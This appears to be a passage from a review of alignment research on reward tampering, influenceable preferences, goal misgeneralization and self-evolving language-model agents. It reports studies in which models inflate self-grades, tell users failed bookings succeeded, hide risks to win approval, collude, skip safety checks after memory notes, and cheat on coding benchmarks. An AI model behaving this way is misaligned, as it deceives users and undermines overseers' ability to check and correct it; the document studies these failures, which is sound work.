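The equivalent process can have an objective that nobody would have chosen. In the example, 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D rewards the child for doing badly as a doctor. Unriggable processes can also go badly wrong in practice. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. A coin flip decides which side the agent plays, and it is normally rewarded if that side wins. Before the flip, the agent may swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap and then loses on purpose, because losing is much easier than winning.

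An unriggable agent never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse than some alternative under every reward function it might learn. If its best policy were like this, then for each reward function there would be a number above anything that policy could earn and below anything the alternative could. The average of these numbers, weighted by how likely the agent is to learn each reward function, would be the same under both policies because the learning process is unriggable. The alternative would be worth more than this average and the agent's policy less, so the agent's policy couldn't be the best.

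Any riggable process can be made to produce this mistake by changing the rewards its reward functions give, without changing how the agent learns. At some point, two actions a and a′ must lead the agent to expect different reward functions. Suppose the reward function it learns by taking a gives 1 for a and 2 for a′, and the one it learns by taking a′ gives −1 for a and 0 for a′. The agent takes a, which scores 1, over a′, which scores 0, even though both reward functions give more for a′. The child would make the same mistake if it lost a point for asking its mother under both reward functions. It would still ask her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking its father.

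### The parent gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a version of this example, in a gridworld four squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the middle row, with its father one square west and its mother two squares east. Money is one square north of the agent, and a stethoscope is one square south. Reaching the money earns a reward of 10 under R_B, reaching the stethoscope earns 1 under R_D, and every move subtracts 0.1. The first parent the agent visits determines its reward function. If it visits neither, it gives each reward function half weight.

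Working through these rules gives the value of each plan by the agent's own measure:

| Plan | Mother says banker, father doctor | Both say doctor | Independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the money | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Go straight to the stethoscope | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ask the father, then act on the answer | 0.7 | 0.7 | 5.2 |
| Ask the mother, then act on the answer | 9.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

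When the agent knew that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor", it went to ask its mother and then returned to take the money, for a total reward of 9.5. Going straight to the money would have given a reward of 9.9, but the money counts for only half until the agent has asked, so it made four extra moves to ask a question whose answer it already knew. Someone reading a log of this episode would see an agent that consulted a parent and followed the answer.

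When both parents would say "doctor", the agent did not ask them. Asking would have committed it to the stethoscope, worth at most 0.7, while half of the money was worth 4.9. Its true reward for taking the money was −0.1, because both answers would have been "doctor".

When the parents' answers were independent, the agent asked its father because he was closer, and valued this at 5.2. Armstrong and colleagues take the mother's answer as the correct one, which makes the true value 2.45, the average of 5.2 when the parents agree and −0.3 when they disagree and the agent collects the wrong object. By the same standard, going straight for the money without asking anyone would have been worth 4.9, more than acting on the father's answer, which carried no information about the mother's.

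If the father's answer had been the correct one, asking him would have been the right policy. The agent's refusal to ask is stronger evidence of a problem, because it ended up wrong by either parent's standard.

The agents found these policies by trial and error, without any cunning. They used Q-learning in a world of 36 states (12 squares times three possible states of belief).

### Does a change of objective earn credit?

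A counting agent's choices also affect the objective it learns, so its learning process is riggable too. But the agent doesn't necessarily plan to exploit this. It compares plans using its current preferences, so a plan doesn't rank higher for making the agent's later preferences easier to satisfy.

An agent that did get such credit would behave differently on the lake. Suppose it starts with one count each for the goal, ice and the hole, keeps a single tally, and scores its second 15-move episode by the preferences it learned in the first. If it falls into the hole on the third move both times, the second episode scores 2 ln(3/18) + 13 ln(14/18), or about −6.9 nats. If it stays on the ice both times, the second episode scores 15 ln(16/18), or about −1.8 nats, so the agent would do better to stay on the ice and learn to prefer it.

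Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse similar differences in planning. In one of their gridworlds, an agent should bring diamonds to a goal area, but its reward function at first pays for rocks instead. Passing the user corrects the reward function, and stepping on certain other squares changes it directly. They work out what an optimal agent of each kind would do:

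| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Makes rocks and diamonds both pay, then collects both |
| Uses its current reward function and allows for later changes to it | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Uses its current reward function and ignores later changes | Doesn't avoid the user, and gathers diamonds |
| Treats the intended reward function as a hidden fact | Visits the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds |

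The counting agent most resembles the agent that ignores later changes. This approach works in the diamond gridworld because a user can correct the agent. The lake has no such user, so the counting agent's accidents determine its preferences, even though it has no incentive to steer those preferences.

### Learning what a parent would have said

Armstrong and colleagues propose counterfactual learning as a way to make a learning process uninfluenceable. In their example, an agent that has to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. Counterfactual learning instead has the agent maximise the reward someone would have written if nobody had switched it on, and a note written by the agent is no evidence of what that reward would have been.

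Formally, the designer chooses a default policy π, and the agent learns the reward function it would have learned by following π:

P(R | μ) = Σₕ P(h | π, μ) P(R | h)

The environment now determines the probability of each reward function, so the agent's actual behaviour can't change it. In the gridworld, the default policy was to move east three times. The first two moves took the agent to its mother, and the third ran into the wall, which ended the episode. When the agent already knew her answer, it went straight to the right object, scoring 9.9 if she would say "banker" and 0.9 if she would say "doctor". When it didn't know, it passed up the chance to ask its father and asked her instead, scoring 5.0. It followed the mother's answer because the designers had made that the default, and the remedy doesn't show whether that was a good choice.

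It also requires the agent to predict events that didn't happen. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent can learn to do this if the process that produces the reward function works the same way whether or not the agent follows the default. They also identify some drawbacks:

- The agent may ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the default policy.
- It still has a reason to seek information, and might press the user for it forcefully.
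- The computation can be expensive.

Armstrong and colleagues add that the designer may have to define terms like "asking" and "parent" precisely, which is an unsolved problem in itself.

The hardest requirement is that the designer must settle the learning process in advance. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if humans can modify it at run time. People usually step in because of something the agent has done, so the agent's behaviour affects which changes they make. A designer who blocks this influence also loses the ability to fix mistakes in the learning process later. As a compromise, Everitt and colleagues suggest an agent that learns in an uninfluenceable way but plans as if nobody will ever change its learning process. Such an agent has no reason to resist or provoke a change.

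### When the person's preferences can change

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning also treats the intended reward function as a hidden fact, with the robot learning a parameter θ that only the human knows. This prevents the robot from influencing its own objective only if θ stays fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its dynamic reward Markov decision process, θ represents the person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions, which the AI's actions can change.

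In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. Bob dislikes the first one and gives it a reward of −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he gives each later one 100. If the system maximises the sum of the rewards Bob gives at each step, showing him conspiracy theories produces a positive total from the third step (−100 + 100 + 100 = 100). Carroll and colleagues say that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly have this objective. They prove that, for a simple class of such problems, influencing the person is optimal over a long enough horizon if it raises the average reward per step above the best the system could achieve without influence.

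Shortening the horizon helps in Bob's case but not in every case. Clickbait gets a high reward immediately but loses the user's trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, but one with a longer horizon may not.

*MONA* (2025) describes training an agent only on the reward for its next action, a reward that reflects an overseer's judgement of the action's longer-term merits. The agent then has no incentive to spend several steps setting up an exploit. In the parent gridworld, looking one move ahead would stop the pointless walk to the mother. But the agent would always go straight for the money, even when both parents would say "doctor", unless the overseer rated a step towards a parent more highly.

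Carroll and colleagues' results also show that under counterfactual learning, an AI can still change a person even though it can't influence which preferences it serves. In their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. Left alone, he would never pursue it, and if he did, he would hate the life. An AI that serves the preferences he would have had without it will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though each step scores −10 under his new preferences.

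Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, including the person's initial, final and moment-to-moment preferences, and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious. A system that optimizes Bob's initial preferences, for instance, would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he was one when it started. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing.

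They also note that the same mathematics can describe influence that people would welcome. If we replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons that a child dislikes at first and later loves, many parents would want the system to continue. The structure of the problem doesn't determine which influence is legitimate, so a designer has to decide.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that since AI systems inevitably shape what people want, designers should govern this influence rather than treat preferences as fixed targets. Their paper is conceptual, but some of the psychology it reviews poses a problem for counterfactual learning. People are more likely to favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, though the odds are the same. A default policy of asking the mother would therefore also have to specify how the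 agent words the question. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that users are more likely to trust a more strongly aligned system, which gives it more influence over their values.

### Language models that influence their own reward

Recent experiments show language models learning to influence the source of their reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) had two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters do a task and then grade their own answers. When the grade was used as the reward, Llama-3.1-8B's reward on summarisation rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With an external reward, both were about 0.20.

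The models' average grade for their own summaries exceeded accuracy by 0.92 when the grade affected the reward and by about 0.55 when it didn't. Separating the two therefore removed much of the inflation, but the models remained overconfident. Inflation was also much lower, at about 0.20, when the models classified film reviews, where the right answer is clearer.

When the reward comes from users, a model can raise it by influencing them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on approval from simulated users. In one setting, a booking failed with an error the user couldn't see, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. This misled the user about the outcome but didn't change what the user wanted.

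Another setting was more like Bob's. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who did had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which greatly increased the share of users who tried it. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic because it assumes every user would respond this way.

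A separate experiment tested a similar assumption in conversations where users sought support for a harmful habit. Even when only 2% of users would reward encouragement of the habit, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and encouraged only them. Adding safety data to training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the model's scores on safety evaluations. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

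## Do agents trained on a correct reward learn the goal behind it?

Even if the reward function is correct and nobody can tamper with it, the trained agent may pursue something other than what the designer intended. Reinforcement learning only strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward in training, without copying the reward function into the agent. If the Frisbee never leaves square 6 during training, for example, the result can be an agent that just heads for that square.

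Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization. The agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. "Reach square 6" is a proxy goal, one that earns about the same reward in training as the intended goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows in general terms that goal misgeneralization may occur when the training environment is ambiguous between goals. The same ambiguity makes rewards partially identifiable in IRL, but here it lies in the agent's own experience.

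An agent that exploits a loophole in a badly written reward scores well on that reward, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly on its written reward once the situation changes.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experiments on this question. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10. The agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so it couldn't memorise a route, but the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level, still avoiding the enemies and obstacles.

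Such an agent often picks up the coin by accident. In a later test, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, and the small difference may only reflect better survival. When Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible in *Goal Misgeneralization*, their agent scored almost the same as before, so it was clearly not looking for the coin.

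Varying the coin's position slightly during training largely fixed the problem in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. Shah and colleagues varied its position only within the last 20% of each level, and their agents then went for coins anywhere in the level.

Other tasks needed more variety in training. When Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, but the mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

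In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had indicated whether the colour or the shape mattered, so a designer who wanted the agent to seek lines would have had to include yellow objects of other shapes in training.

The proxy can also be a step toward the goal. In a game of keys and chests, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was sensible. When keys instead outnumbered chests two to one, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it could use only half the keys. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it had already collected, which the game displayed in a corner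 of the screen.

### When the agent changes its own situation

A proxy goal can fail when the only change after training is a longer episode. In a 14×14 gridworld that Shah and colleagues built, an agent earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 each time a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster on contact. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around them, so they learned to collect shields. In 200-step episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, which meant they collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

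The short episodes did contain evidence of the intended goal, since the agents sometimes earned reward for eating apples and never for picking up a shield. But a preference for shields worked well enough in 25 steps that training put little pressure on the agents to lose it.

In a second gridworld, an agent received a reward of 1 for each tree it chopped down, and trees grew back faster when more were standing. The agent kept learning throughout, with no separate test. At first it was so bad at chopping that any improvement increased its reward. Then it became good enough to clear nearly the whole forest, and received almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. When the researchers stopped trees from growing back on bare land, the forest never recovered, so continued learning can correct a proxy goal only if the damage is reversible.

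Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are little evidence of how common it is. They found one example in an existing system, where an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they paired the agent with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that bot too and did far worse than an agent moving at random, although it could observe its own negative rewards.

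### Average reward and worst-case regret

The monster gridworld suggests that a few informative episodes may not be enough to teach an agent the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why, and what kind of training would be enough.

They treat an environment as a collection of levels. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy goal gets a true return more than C below the best possible. A return is the total reward for an episode, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. The dangerous case is when α is near 0 and β is near 1.

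Ordinary training maximises the average return over the training levels, but in practice it stops at a policy that is only nearly optimal, within ε of the highest possible average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, these nearly optimal policies include one that pursues the proxy perfectly and loses more than βC in deployment. During training, this policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so it loses at most α on average.

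If the cheese is worth 1 and lies in the corner of the maze 99% of the time, a mouse that always goes to the corner earns an average reward of at least 0.99. Training that allows a shortfall of 0.02 can't rule this mouse out, even though the mouse might score close to 0 in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. The theorem shows that training permits such a policy, but it doesn't show that training will find it.

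The alternative is to train against regret:

regret = best possible return in this level − return the policy gets

Minimax regret training searches for the policy whose worst regret is smallest. An adversary, usually another program, picks the levels where the policy's regret is highest. For the corner-seeking mouse, it would pick only mazes where the cheese is not in the corner. The mouse's regret would then be close to 1 instead of 0.01, far too high for its policy to count as nearly optimal.

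Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best possible return in deployment, whichever of the available levels appear there. An agent that can see which level it is in could in principle play every level perfectly, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore falls at most ε short of the best possible return on any level.

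It matters that the adversary looks for high regret and not just low scores, because an adversary looking for low scores could choose mazes where a wall seals off the cheese. Every policy scores 0 in such a maze, so the agent would learn nothing there about which goal to pursue. Regret is also 0, so an adversary looking for high regret gains nothing by choosing it.

The researchers tested this in three gridworlds, varying α from one level in 100,000 to one in ten. The table shows roughly how common distinguishing levels had to be before ordinary training produced the intended behaviour.

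| Gridworld | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | 10% |

The 2% that had been enough in CoinRun is therefore not a safe rule of thumb.

They used two existing methods for minimax regret. One, a form of prioritised level replay, stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the stored levels. With cheese in the corner, every version worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. The best version of ACCEL succeeded in all three gridworlds even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

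However, calculating regret requires knowing the best possible return, which that version got from a program that solved each level. Without such a program, the methods used the highest return the agent had achieved on the level. Suppose an agent could open three chests but has never opened more than one. If it opens one now, its estimated regret is 0 and the adversary switches to other levels, although its true regret is two chests. In the keys and chests gridworld, these errors were serious enough that ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

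Rare levels were the other difficulty, because level replay can't store a level it has never come across. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes to levels couldn't turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed changes that could, ACCEL prevented the failure even with α = 0.

With an adversary, the designer doesn't have to know the proxy goal in advance, which is an advantage over adding variety by hand. The method still requires a simulator that can produce levels where the proxy and intended goals lead to different behavior, for example by moving the cheese, and a reward that remains correct in those levels.

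### Which goal does training produce?

The theorems don't determine which of the possible goals an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal, or that give them something to collect more often, as keys do. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict an agent's goal from its training.

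In one study, researchers trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them again with another object. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. In the yellow gem experiment, colour had more influence, so which feature matters more probably depends on the particular objects and networks.

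Goals from the first round also persisted after the second. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which each feature of an object has a value. Training raises the values of the goal's features, with more noticeable features gaining more, until the goal's overall value reaches a fixed level.

Suppose that level is 1, all values start at 0, and shape gains four times as much as colour. Training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 0.8 and "red" 0.2. If the agent then trains on a red ring, "red" already supplies 0.2, so training adds only the remaining 0.8. Split four to one, this brings "ring" to 0.64 and "red" to 0.36. The red ring is now worth 1, but the red cross is worth 0.8 + 0.36 = 1.16. With these made-up numbers, the agent would still prefer its old goal to the one it has just learned.

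The full model has 57 adjustable numbers for 298 agents, including some trained with distracting objects in the maze. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one round of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the rounds did nearly as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences. The experiments also used only one type of network in one type of maze. Still, they are a reason to doubt that retraining an agent on the right goal will remove the wrong one.

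### Treating the written reward as evidence

Minimax regret training needs a reward that is right even in unusual situations, but a designer may have thought only about ordinary ones. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the training environment, not as a definition of the goal in every environment.

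They assume that rewards are weighted sums of features, as in IRL. Let w* be the weights the designer has in mind and w̃ the weights the designer writes down. An agent that followed w̃ in the training environment would produce some average feature counts, φ̃. The model of the designer is

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃)

so a designer is likelier to write a reward if it leads to behaviour in training that the designer would value. A large β means the designer is good at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the designer had any particular weights w in mind:

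P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the agent's prior belief, and Z(w) sums exp(β w · φ̃) over every reward the designer might have written. Calculating Z(w) exactly would mean solving a planning problem for each of those rewards. One shortcut is to pretend that the designer gave β demonstrations of the behaviour w̃ produces in training, and to run maximum-entropy IRL on them.

The main test was a gridworld called Lavaland. The designer wanted a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt to grass. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 5% lava, which the designer never thought about, so the written reward had no penalty for it.

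The training map has no lava, so the lava count in φ̃ is 0 whatever reward the designer writes. The formula therefore multiplies the weight on lava by 0 wherever it appears, and the robot's belief about that weight doesn't change. The robot learns that the designer prefers dirt to grass and that the written reward gives no information about lava.

Knowing this doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. If it thinks the weight on lava is equally likely to be 10 or −10, the average is 0, and a robot that maximises expected reward will take a short cut through the lava. The researchers therefore had the robot draw several sets of weights from its beliefs and plan for the worst of them at each step. If one set puts −10 on lava, the robot goes around it.

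Robots that planned this way entered lava much less often than robots that took the written reward literally. They also coped with a version that resembles CoinRun, in which the readings from two sensors always matched during training but differed on lava, which one sensor classed as grass and the other as the target. The robots went to the real target, which both sensors classed correctly. They did less well when the reward depended on a terrain classifier, which could misclassify a square of lava as the target.

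Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot's caution would lead it to avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. They suggest that a robot could use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions, which would be better than avoiding everything new, if someone is there to answer.

The method also depends on its model of the designer, which allows for mistakes but not systematic ones. For example, suppose the training map had contained lava, and the written reward had sent the robot through it because the designer forgot to penalise lava. The robot would have taken the omission as evidence that lava was acceptable.

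Inverse reward design also needs an agent that plans from an explicit reward. The CoinRun agent is a neural network that turns images into moves, and it has no list of reward weights to be unsure about. For networks like this, Shah and colleagues suggest training several and deferring to a person when the networks disagree. They warn that requiring all the networks to agree before the agent acts could make it too cautious.

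### A goal or a set of habits?

Shah and colleagues count an agent's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the agent does well at that task. The agent needs no internal representation of the goal or desire to pursue it, so this definition avoids the question of whether an agent that runs to the right has a goal at all.

Langosco and colleagues test whether an agent is goal-directed by comparing how probable its path would be for a goal-seeker with an unknown goal and for a device that follows fixed rules. In a 20×20 gridworld, paths that headed for the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route. But the researchers constructed these paths themselves, and they say the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger worlds.

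The behaviour of their CoinRun agent looks more like a habit of moving right than the pursuit of any destination. When they made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the agent passed through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases. Yet the part of the network that predicts future reward gave its highest values to positions at the wall, and the coin had no clear effect on those values.

The distinction matters when something gets in the agent's way. An agent with a goal should look for another route, while a habit may stop working or lead the agent somewhere else.

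One test is to push the agent off its usual path. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) did this in a maze where a green or purple signal at the start shows which of two goals gives the reward. The agent learned a different route for each colour, so its location was enough to tell it which goal to approach and it could forget the signal. When a patch of ice pushed it from one route to the other, it could no longer choose the right goal. It had only lost track of the signal, but an observer might have concluded that it had learned to pursue the wrong goal.

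One can read a policy directly if it is simple enough. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a small decision tree. The agent learned to get past lava to a goal in the top right corner, but its tree contained only rules for following the wall and not stepping into lava. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck. Training on varied layouts fixed this.

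Another test is whether an agent's choices are consistent with each other. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score, fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs, and used them to predict the rest. In about 90% of cases, they correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Training did not require this consistency. Unrelated habits would be unlikely to produce it, although a simple tendency to approach crosses might.

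The most direct test is to find the goal inside the network and change it. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a maze network that Langosco's team had trained with the cheese in a 5×5 area at the top right. They found that 11 of the 128 channels at one stage of the network tracked the cheese's position. When they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse's most likely move at a fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes.

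Raising just one of the 32,768 activations at that stage often sent the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze. This is good evidence of something like a goal, because the mouse used its ordinary maze-solving skill to reach a target that existed only inside the network.

However, the corner wasn't the network's only goal. At forks where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner, Mini and colleagues could predict its choice 82.4% of the time from three distances, compared with 71.4% if they always guessed the cheese. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was nearby.

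*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no such test can be objective. Tests of behaviour depend on how one defines goals and agents, and tests of internal states depend on how one interprets those states. This is a reasonable objection to claims about an agent's true goal, but a designer often only needs to predict what the agent will do. For example, the designer can close the mouse's usual route to see whether it still reaches the corner.

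## Do language-model agents that learn from their own experience keep to what was intended?

People usually give a language-model agent its task in words, so it doesn't have to infer a goal from rewards or accidents. But many agents now also learn from a record of their own past tasks, and the lessons they draw can conflict with what their instructions meant.

### What the agent keeps

A language-model agent that learns from its own experience stores something after each task. On a new task, it reads the stored items that look relevant along with its instructions. Some agents store the full record of what they saw and did, while others distil it into short strategies. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that also rewrite and delete their own memories, and warns that repeated summarising can gradually distort facts. Agents can also save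 new tools or edit their own standing instructions.

An agent can learn from its experience without any change to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) writes the probability of an output X as P(X | θ, C), where θ stands for the parameters and C for the context, all the text the model reads before it answers. Stored memories, strategies and tools change C, while only further training changes θ, as when a model sets itself practice problems and learns from the results. Deleting a bad memory removes its influence, but undoing a change to the parameters takes more training or an older copy of the model.

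### Learning from good ratings

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B that had distilled strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. With these strategies in its context, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% without them, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The agent neither refused nor fulfilled the remaining quarter of requests, so the fall in refusals overstates the rise in harm.

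A second experiment used 40 cases set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, a model received a history of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new query. In one case, a medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. On average, seven models undermined the interests of the user or another party in 71.8% of cases by repeating what had scored well. They never did so without the histories.

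Because the researchers wrote the histories, these cases don't show how often an agent would produce such a history on its own. The researchers also simulated 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B. The agent's safety was stable for the first 50 rounds. The agent then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed. This resembles the first fall on the frozen lake, where one chance outcome changed the agent's later behavior.

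In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would learn a habit from success on easy problems that served them badly on hard ones. The agents could solve a maths problem by reasoning alone, with a penalty of 0.2, or by running code, with a penalty of 0.7. The reward for a correct answer was 1.2 on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Running code therefore gives a higher expected score if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than about 42 percentage points on an easy problem, or 10 on a hard one.

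The table shows results on hard problems before the agents had any experience and after the longest exposure to easy ones. DPO and GRPO are training methods the researchers used to encourage appropriate use of code.

| Model | Used code, before → after | Correct answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
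| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |

The GRPO model gained about 0.20 per hard problem by running less code, but lost about 0.70 through extra wrong answers. All four models lost more than they gained. They had learned a sensible lesson on easy problems and kept applying it to hard ones, where it no longer helped. This resembles goal misgeneralization, except that the models' parameters did not change.

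In another test, eight agents repeatedly chose whether to collude. In one version, colluders gained 20% if enough agents joined in and lost 20% if too few did, while the others kept what they had. Colluding was therefore profitable on average if it was more likely than not to succeed. Training against collusion lowered it at first. When only two or four colluders were needed, early successes drove the rate back up over three rounds, but when six or eight were needed, early failures discouraged the agents and so reinforced the training.

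### Harm from harmless tasks

An agent can become less safe even if it was never rewarded for bad behaviour. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let seven models gather experience from benign tasks only, with their parameters frozen, and then gave them harmful requests. In a web browser, GPT-4o carried out 37% of these requests before it had any experience and 50% afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 17% to 23%. All seven models became less safe on all three benchmarks. When household agents gathered experience during use, their safety dropped early and none returned to its starting level.

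Longer prompts can also make a model behave worse, so the researchers replaced the memories with extra system instructions of the same length. In this experiment, GPT-4o carried out 51% of harmful requests with the memories and 38% with the extra instructions, so length alone explains little of the decline.

They then examined cases in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the memories responsible contained procedures for completing tasks, with little about when to stop. Others only helped the agent format its output, so that it could complete a harmful task it had previously failed at. This made the agent more able to do harm, but doesn't show that it was more willing. These formatting memories accounted for 18–39% of the household cases, depending on the model, and at most 17% of the browser cases.

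In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested newer models. Their agents first did low-stakes coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent recorded this in a note. Later, in simulated high-stakes tasks such as changing a payment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with such a note skipped a necessary check in 66–81% of episodes, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35–58%. Without notes, both models skipped the check less than 1% of the time.

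The agents overgeneralised both when writing notes and when reading their memories. Of 599 notes, 93% gave broader permission than the user had. The two models also skipped checks in 10–60% of episodes when they had only the original transcript, which added nothing to what the user had said.

In a variant, the user asked the agent to prioritise speed on one task. A judge model classed 77–99% of the resulting notes as standing goals, depending on which model wrote the notes. Only 32 of 575 notes tied the request to that task. This is the most literal case of an agent acquiring a goal from its own experience, since the goal is written in its memory.

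The effects varied between models. After agents had legitimately updated some outdated software tests, Claude Opus 4.8's rate of cheating on a coding benchmark rose from 29% to 74%, while Claude Fable 5's barely changed. But other memories did mislead Fable 5. When given notes from users who had suffered from uncritical feedback, it claimed to find flaws in 54% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without notes.

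*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared personal-assistant agents that could save changes to their memory procedures, instructions or tools with paired agents that couldn't. The comparison used three models and 48 sequences of tasks. The learning agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%), and the paired agents failed none.

The zero for non-learning agents largely reflects how the tests were chosen, because the researchers searched for cases in which only the learning agent failed. Across all the candidate tests generated, learning agents failed 32% of the time and non-learning agents 24%. This eight-point gap is a fairer estimate, though it may still be too high because the researchers' search method repeatedly revised tasks to expose failures in the learning agents. In the selected tests, learning agents completed 47.2% of tasks and non-learning agents 35.7%, so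 turning learning off would reduce the number of tasks completed.

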